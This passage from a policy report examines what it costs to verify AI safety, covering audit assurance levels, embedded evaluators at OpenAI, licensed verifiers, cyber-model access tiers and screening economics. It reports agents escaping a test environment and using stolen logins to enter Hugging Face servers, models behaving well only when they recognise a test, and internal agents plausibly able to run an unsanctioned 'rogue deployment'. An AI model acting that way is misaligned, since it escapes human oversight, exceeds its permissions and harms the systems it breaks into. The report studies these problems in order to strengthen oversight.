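If two governments split the $1 billion annual cost evenly, each would have to value the agreement at more than $500 million a year for it to be worth joining. As in past arms control, a larger budget would not persuade a government that feared what inspectors might learn.

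Even a large budget would not guarantee that the regime finds a violation. A container-sized site would not look distinctive in satellite images, however many were taken, and more inspectors would not help if nobody had identified the building to inspect. Extra money could fund research into better chips and sensors, but the funding would have to come years before they were needed.

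## Audits in practice: the cost of checking safety claims

A verifier that had found every data centre and counted every chip would still not know whether the models trained there were safe. To find out, an auditor has to check developers' claims about their models, for example that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, or that staff would notice if an AI agent left its test environment. These claims can't be checked by simple counting, and the result depends on the auditor's skill and time and on how much the developer lets the auditor see.

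### Why tests seldom prove safety

One successful attack shows that a model is dangerous, but a series of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Like clean results from random checks of a data centre's requests, failed attacks only put an upper limit on how often failures occur, and even a low limit can allow many failures in a heavily used product.

An auditor needs about 30,000 test runs with no break-ins to be 95 per cent confident that an agent breaks into systems it should leave alone in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. At a hypothetical $10 of computing per run, this would cost $300,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would cost $3 million.

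Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test, among the limits of testing a model just before release. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the auditor learns nothing new from extra runs of the same kind.

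The testers' skill also affects the result. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack for one team may write one for a team with better prompts and tools. If only the weaker team tests the model, the developer can truthfully say that the testers found no danger, although a stronger team would have found it.

An audit can also be right about one part of a company and misleading about the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. A company may have a well-behaved public model and a riskier internal one that the auditor never sees. The company may also relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still cause harm as part of an agent that chains many steps. Good controls on the public product also achieve little if a thief can copy the weights and run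 the model without them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. An outsider would have had to be inside the company at the time to catch it.

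### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits. In January 2026 he and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it would probably miss | Rough cost |
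|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents, written statements from the company | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months; some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, compute records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
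| 3: high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception using compromised monitoring equipment or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

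The levels differ most in how much the auditor accepts without checking. At level 1, the auditor largely believes what the company says. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. At level 3, somebody other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Level 4 is meant to satisfy a rival state and relies on hardware checks and compute accounting that researchers are still developing.

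A level 1 audit has almost no chance of exposing a company that sets out to deceive its auditors. In the inspection game, inspections that rarely find violations can't deter them, however frequent the inspections are, so buying more level 1 audits would not deter such a company. Level 1 audits are useful against carelessness, which may well be more common than deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, level 3 possibly by early 2027 and level 4 possibly by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The last date looks optimistic beside Ansari's estimates, which imply that on-chip mechanisms would not be widespread before late 2031. However, auditing one company requires far fewer of these mechanisms than verifying a treaty does.

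The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to these price estimates. Many of its contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations, so they know the work well but would also gain from more of it. Still, even $5 million a year would be only 2.5 per cent of the cost of a $200 million training run, which suggests the fee is unlikely to stop a large developer from hiring auditors.

### Money, staff and computing

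Funding for evaluators has recently grown a lot. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions METR received in all of 2024. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched and wanted $13 million to cover 14 people, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

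Staff limit the number of audits more than money does. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years of work. At the $240,000 per person per year that the Congressional Budget Office assumed for enforcing chip controls, the labour would cost about $480,000, though AI researchers probably cost more. If 50 METR employees did nothing else, they could complete about 25 assessments of this size a year, while $71 million would pay for about 70 audits at $1 million each.

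Evaluating AI agents also takes a lot of computing, which developers often provide. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and tokens (free use of the models), according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Evaluators' accounts therefore don't show the full cost of a large agent evaluation.

This arrangement lets non-profits test expensive models, but it also gives the developer influence over how much they can prove. If the developer supplies enough computing for 3,000 runs and none fail, the non-profit can only show that failures occur less than about once in 1,000 tasks. It can't buy more runs elsewhere if the model exists only on the developer's machines.

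Refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditing laws, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what they avoid saying as a result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for its evaluators' work, but says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government funds. Pooled funding would remove the pressure created by the fee, but developers would still decide which evaluators get access.

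### Laws and pledges that create demand

Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to invite outsiders in. Several governments and companies have since made rules or promises about it.

| Rule or promise | What it provides for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026 |
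| California AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal role for independent verification organisations | Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced it in July 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies partner with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary; President Trump presented it in late September 2026 |
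| Anthropic's pledge | Independent evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic announced the arrangement with Faculty in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's pledge | Evaluators receive "employee-like access" | OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in November 2026 |

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits suit the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its rules for deciding on a release, better than they suit its models, which developers can change within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic audits with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

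The two California laws deal mainly with the supply of auditors. Newsom left it to a group of experts, due to report in November 2026, to consider whether to require embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months. The group was also to consider whether the state should define an adequate audit. Without a definition, a company could keep a promise to hire an auditor by buying a very shallow audit.

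Mandatory assessments have drawbacks too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. Both could be right, since a law can more easily make a company open its records than make its staff volunteer information the auditor forgot to ask for.

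Insurers may create demand for audits even where no law requires them. Brundage expects some to insist on an audit before covering companies that build or depend on AI. An insurer that has to pay for accidents would want the audit to be accurate, but it would care about harm to others only as far as its policy covered that harm.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams tested early versions of GPT-5, which it released in 2025, for deception, help with laboratory work and skill in cyberattacks, among other things. In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI recommended broader, continuous assessments inside developers in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover the monitoring and permissions of internal agents as well as the models'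 own behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that deeper access leads to findings that public testing would miss. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. A customer testing a public model could not have learned how the company used its internal ones. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

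OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

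Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI pays nothing to Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs, supplies the equipment and approves each staff member who takes part. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

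The evaluator can't publish results about unreleased models. This is a large gap, because the risk from internal models is one of the main reasons for placing evaluators inside a company. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the board of its foundation. The public will have to trust that committee to act on any findings about a model that only OpenAI uses.

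Critics say the pilots fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

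Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledges METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come from the announcements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge.

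Transluce's pilot looks closest to assurance level 1, although its access to documents goes somewhat beyond that level. Apollo's four months and access to training data bring it nearer to level 2. But level 2 assumes auditors can interview staff across several departments, and OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. Apollo has secured the right to explain these conditions publicly, so readers can at least judge how far to trust its conclusions.

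A state may learn more through a lawsuit than an auditor can at a company's invitation, because the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation.

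Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property, and the three researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

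OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. OpenAI also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remains committed to outside assessors. It did not publish details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

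The public evidence can't settle which account is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them can have seen the evidence. A company needs to stop its staff from giving away secrets, and an employee who shares too much with an evaluator may have good intentions. But a company can also easily use a rule against sharing secrets to punish someone for other reasons, because outsiders can't examine the secrets.

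Either way, the dismissals make it riskier for employees to talk to outsiders. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. In the earlier whistleblowing example, a site with 50 employees had a 39 per cent chance of at least one report. If fear halved each person's chance of speaking, that figure would fall to 22 per cent, and METR could not make up for the lost conversations by spending more.

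With a written list of approved contacts, like the one in OpenAI's pilots, employees at least know which conversations are safe, but the company also chooses which employees the assessors can speak to freely. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion, which would discourage anyone with a concern about OpenAI itself. A protected channel to a regulator or a court-appointed monitor would avoid this problem if the law also protected the employee's job.

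### Licensed private verifiers

In 2025, Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed a market for verification. The government would set the required safety outcomes and license private organisations to test whether developers meet them. Developers could choose to take part, and certified ones would gain partial protection from some lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

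The approach is attractive because specialists would compete to find better and faster tests while elected governments decided how much safety to require. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also sees licensing as a protection against lenient audits. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their models. OpenAI has said it supports the part of the FRONTIER Act that would create such organisations.

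In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies that licences don't remove the incentive to please the client. If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, they will prefer one that is quick, cheap and unlikely to object. Some of the developers' customers will not mind, because much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on other people. A verifier that did more than the legal minimum would lose business.

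Scholl's main evidence comes from credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe the bundle was. If an employee at one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The agencies had government approval, much as Fathom's verifiers would. Scholl argues that honest ratings would have lost the agencies market share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

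The evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the energy company Enron, which it had audited, collapsed in scandal, so a damaged reputation can destroy an auditor. But Scholl says governments have since avoided closing large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. That is less than an auditor would charge one client in a year at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a level 2 audit.

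Verifiers have much less incentive to be honest when bad audits take years to discover. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a client it keeps by being lenient, and would lose a licence worth $10 million if the government exposed it. Suppose also that it values money a year from now at about 10 per cent less than money today. If exposure takes ten years, ten years of profit are worth $3.1 million today, while the lost licence is worth $3.9 million. Leniency is then more profitable unless the chance of exposure is about 80 per cent or more. If exposure takes two years, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough to make honesty more profitable.

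A public body that re-examined audits could shorten the delay. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that supervises company accountants. Repeating one audit in ten each year would add about 10 per cent to the total cost of auditing. A lenient verifier would then have a 19 per cent chance of being caught within two years, if the repeat audit always revealed the fault. Bova's model also depends on a government that can discover what auditors missed.

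The government could also assign auditors at random, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition meant to improve the tests. Some competition could survive if the government assigned more work to verifiers whose audits had held up when re-examined. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the developer. But the government would need enough expertise to judge them, and private verifiers were proposed partly to avoid that need.

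The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder for verifiers to stay independent. Independence rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. A verifier that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same fees from each, would need at least seven of them to stay below 15 per cent. Most specialist verifiers would have to find other work or be paid from a pooled fund.

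Scholl's case is strong against a market in which developers choose and pay their verifiers and nobody repeats the audits. His case against licensing itself is weaker, because random assignment, pooled fees and repeated audits would each remove part of the incentive he describes. These measures would also bring back much of the public expense that a private market was meant to avoid.

### Letting AI do the checking

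The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a lot of material and little time. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually had six. They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, though they judged the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and left out key details.

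An invented example shows why they might have used the agents anyway. Suppose an investigation has 100,000 transcripts of agents' actions, and 100 of them contain serious misconduct. At five minutes each, one person working full time would need more than four years to read them all. Three people working eight hours a day for six days could read about 1,700.

Suppose an AI system reads every transcript, flags 80 per cent of the serious cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent transcripts. People then have to read only about 1,080 transcripts, which takes 90 hours, and they find 80 of the 100 serious cases. Without the AI system, people reading 1,700 transcripts at random would find about two.

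The system is much less useful for showing that nothing else is wrong. The 20 cases it missed are among the almost 99,000 transcripts it cleared. In their remaining 54 hours, the investigators can check about 650 of these, which gives them a 12 per cent chance of finding at least one missed case. They could measure the system's error rate by planting transcripts of known misconduct, but the result might not hold for kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to plant.

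Automated auditing therefore makes it much cheaper to find problems but only slightly cheaper to certify that there are none. People also have to test the auditing system itself. If the same company trained both the system and the agents it investigates, they may share weaknesses, and the system may miss the agents' errors as a result. Using systems from several developers would reduce this risk, but the audited company would then have to let its competitors' software read its records.

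Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost of audits over time, but add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. They also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive for an auditor to read directly. This could reduce the security risks of transparency, which limit access more than fees do. However, if the developer supplies the AI that writes the summaries and the auditor can't compare any of them with the originals, the auditor still has to trust the developer.

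## Access controls in practice: the cost of checking who uses models and rented chips

An auditor examines a few developers, but a company that sells access to AI may have millions of customers. Almost all of them are honest, so the company spends most of its checking budget on people who would never have done harm. What a provider can find out about a customer, and at what cost, depends on whether the customer rents chips, uses a hosted model or downloads a model's weights.

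### Chips, hosted models and downloaded weights

Customers who rent chips run their own software on a cloud company's machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already hold much of the information they need to check these customers. Billing records show how much computation each customer used, and basic data on how the hardware is running probably lets the company tell a large training run from inference. But the company can't find out which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

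When a provider hosts a model, users send their requests to the provider. It can monitor the requests, refuse some of them and close a user's account.

Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights no longer needs permission to use them, and the developer can't recall the copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, although the safeguards may still deter casual attackers. Running a large open model takes a lot of hardware, so users without their own have to rent chips, and the only remaining check is the cloud company's.

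| What the user has | What the provider can observe | What the provider can do | Ways round the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Identity, payments, amount of computation, probably the type of work | Refuse the customer or stop the work | A front company; a less strict provider abroad |
| A hosted model | Identity, requests and answers | Refuse a request or close the account | Many small accounts; requests that look harmless |
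| Downloaded weights | Nothing after the download | Nothing | There is no check to avoid |

Checks on chip rental have a large gap, because the company doing the checking may also be the customer, or may depend on the customer for much of its income. Heim and colleagues want the rules to also cover developers that use their own data centres.

### Identity, ownership and purpose

In an identity check, the provider compares a customer's claims with an official record, such as a passport or a company register. This confirms that the customer exists but not who controls it, so the provider may also check ownership. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule that defined a company's "beneficial owner" as anyone who had substantial control over it or owned at least 25 per cent (Federal Register, 2024). Five investors working together could each own 20 per cent and stay below the ownership threshold,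 so the provider would have to work out who controlled the company.

Even a correct identity check may not change who gets access. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's army, but US export law does not restrict AI services to their subsidiaries. A provider that traced the subsidiaries to their parents would have paid for the check and still had no legal duty to refuse service.

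In a purpose review, the provider asks what the customer plans to do and who has authorised it. The purpose is difficult to judge in computer security because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. A tester hired by a bank to break into its systems needs the same help as a thief, so the provider has to rely on evidence about the person and the contract.

Monitoring customers after the provider has admitted them can reveal a change in behaviour, but it works less well when a customer spreads its activity over many accounts. This is a problem with distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers of an existing one. CNAS (2026), another US think tank, quotes a White House memorandum from April 2026 that describes "industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China, to distil American models. Because each account's requests may look ordinary, the provider has to compare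 accounts, which requires it to keep more data about honest users.

Providers can limit these costs by asking little of ordinary users and much more of those who want riskier abilities.

### The American proposals of 2024

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made US cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks.

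The department estimated that compliance would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with the higher figure more than 600 times the lower. It expected 897 companies to spend about 274 hours each learning the rules and setting up a system. It estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the details and file a record, but it did not know how many small resellers offered cloud services.

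The estimate of the government's own costs seems to contain an error. The department estimated that reviewing 500 notifications would cost $409,200, with two officials each spending ten hours per notification at $102.30 an hour. Those inputs give $1,023,000. The published total would be correct if each official spent four hours per notification.

The department considered exempting small companies but decided that attackers would use them, as one would expect from Baker and colleagues' argument about the weakest check. Instead, it offered to exempt any company that could show it had a good programme for preventing abuse.

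In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a separate rule on training compute. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), gives the thresholds as 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster with fast connections. Companies above either threshold would have had to report every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months.

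A cluster at the threshold would have 100,000 chips if each chip could do 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, the cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A training run could therefore start and finish between two quarterly reports, and the government would have known about it in time only from the advance plans.

The government had not finalised either rule when Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting proposal. The customer-identification proposal also rested on an earlier order, from 2021. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the reporting rule as never enacted or finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. The cost figures are therefore forecasts that nobody tested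 in practice.

### Restricted cyber models in 2026

AI companies have set up their own checks, and the strictest apply to models that are good at breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, access to its Mythos Preview model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave access to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

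OpenAI chose a wider release, adding tiers to an existing programme so that users who passed stricter checks could use more powerful tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments by early June. Anthropic also released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards that block work useful to attackers.

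Both companies now have tiers that anyone with a suitable security job can apply for. The table combines the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, with those OpenAI published in November for its Daybreak programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; target of two days for a decision |
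| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools | Evidence of earlier security work; up to 75 users; target of two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that may test systems such as power grids | The most dangerous techniques | Detailed review in collaboration with the US government; up to 25 users; no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work similar to Anthropic's first tier | Review of identity, trust, risk and purpose |
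| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised tests and research | Separate approval and stronger verification |

A security-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in a public catalogue. A smaller firm with neither needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and proof of recent work. A company's own testing team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

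Anthropic can check some of this evidence in public registers. For other requirements, such as background checks on staff, it asks the organisation to attest that it complies, which is cheaper but doesn't verify compliance. Other controls are automatic. For example, Anthropic's developer console turns off the special access if an organisation has more users than its tier allows.

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must have a paid account, verify their identity and use a physical security key to sign in, according to OpenAI's instructions. The key makes it harder for an attacker to avoid the vetting by stealing the login of someone who has already passed.

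Approved users still face restrictions on some models. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its normal safeguards under Daybreak Blue, and even businesses with Daybreak Red need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

### What legitimate users lose

Access controls keep some honest users from doing their work. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative when it launched Fable 5 and that some legitimate security work might go to a different model. Anthropic still warns approved users that its filters may block work their tier allows.

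Users also give up privacy. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. A security firm's data may include unpatched flaws in a client's systems, so storing it creates a valuable target for thieves.

Security firms face a further restriction because they mostly work for clients. OpenAI's ordinary terms do not allow customers to use Daybreak for clients, and OpenAI directs them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires approval for each service a firm sells. New firms may have to wait until they have a track record, even if their staff are skilled, and independent researchers can't apply for the highest tiers.

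Governments can also withdraw access that a company has granted. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision and warning that the restriction would weaken American defences (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for some US organisations after the government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5.

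The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds two objections to restricted release: it may concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and it may divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems. The second objection is weaker when the first users are the people who maintain those systems, as Anthropic intended with its programme.

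A provider can avoid some of these losses by selling the result of the work instead of access to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 and get a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky, because users can't direct the model towards an attack. The provider then needs to know less about each user, but it still has to know whether the code belongs to the customer, since a list of flaws in somebody else's software could help an attacker.

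### A few offenders among many users

Suppose a service has one million users, of whom 100 are offenders. An automatic screen flags 95 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That gives 95 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the flags are correct. If a person reviews every flag at $50 each, the total is about $505,000, or about $5,300 for each offender found.

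If b is the share of users who are offenders, d the share of offenders that the screen flags, f the share of honest users it wrongly flags and r the cost of a review, the cost per offender found is

r × (1 + f × (1 − b) / (d × b))

| Users | Offenders | Offenders flagged | Honest users flagged | False flags | Review cost per offender found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 95% | 1% | 9,999 | $5,300 |
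| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% | 1% | 9,999 | $5,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | $580 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 95% | 1% | 99 | $100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 95% | 1% | 100 | $5,300 |

Catching more offenders barely lowers the cost of finding each one, because nearly all the money goes on false flags. Cutting false flags by 90% lowers that cost by almost 90%. Screening a smaller group lowers it only if offenders make up a larger share of that group. With 100 offenders among 10,000 users, for example, finding each one costs about $100. If the share stays the same, only the total bill falls.

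One argument for putting the most dangerous abilities in a separate tier is that offenders will probably be more common among the people who ask for them. A small tier also makes it practical to check everyone in it. At 20 minutes each, identity checks on a million users would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 167 people, whereas two people could check 10,000 users in less than a year.

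The $5,300 cost per offender leaves out losses to honest users. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the 9,999 honest users the screen flags, and each loses work worth $1,000. That adds about $500,000 and doubles the cost per offender to about $10,600. Both figures hold only if refusing an offender prevents the harm. If half of the refused offenders found an equally good model elsewhere, the cost per offender stopped would double again, to about $21,000.

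That cost may be worth paying to stop someone who would have shut down a hospital, but it is far too much to prevent a $500 fraud. Judging the price of a check therefore requires an estimate of the harm it prevents.

### When more people want the capability

A check that is worth its price today may become too expensive later, according to a RAND model of efforts to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading (Sytsma 2026, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*). In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

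More actors then find the capability worth acquiring. Unless the authorities are willing to give many more of them access, the gap between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate grows. Enforcement has to keep the capability from the actors in that gap, and it fails if this takes more effort than the authorities can sustain, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

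In an invented example that includes the cost of verification, reproducing a capability costs $100 million at first, and 20 actors want it at that price. The cost halves every year, which doubles the number of interested actors. The authorities approve ten actors and spend $1 million a year on checking and excluding each of the others. These controls prevent $200 million of harm a year.

| Year | Cost of reproducing the capability | Actors who want it | Actors to exclude | Annual verification bill | Break-even cost per excluded actor |
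|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 20 | 10 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 1 | $50 million | 40 | 30 | $30 million | $6.7 million |
| 2 | $25 million | 80 | 70 | $70 million | $2.9 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | 160 | 150 | $150 million | $1.3 million |
| 4 | $6.3 million | 320 | 310 | $310 million | $0.65 million |
| 5 | $3.1 million | 640 | 630 | $630 million | $0.32 million |

Control is worth its cost until year 3, but by year 4 it costs $310 million to prevent $200 million of harm. Halving the cost of verification to $500,000 per actor would keep control worthwhile for one more year. Export controls that doubled the cost of reproducing the capability would also delay the whole schedule by a year.

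Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. In the example, if sharing data and automating work let the authorities check four times as many actors for only twice the cost, the bill would be $160 million in year 7 and would pass $200 million only in year 8. A one-time cut in the cost of each check would delay that point much less than keeping the bill from growing in proportion to the number of actors.

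The example assumes that the newcomers add little harm, perhaps because they have less use for the capability. If each would cause more than $1 million of harm a year, excluding them all would still be worthwhile, and the authorities' budget would set the limit instead.

Sytsma concludes that controls delay access to a capability, and that governments should use the delay to restrict whatever else an actor needs to cause harm with it. For a biological weapon, that might include laboratory materials. Such inputs may stay scarce after the AI model becomes easy to obtain.

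### How long a check keeps its value

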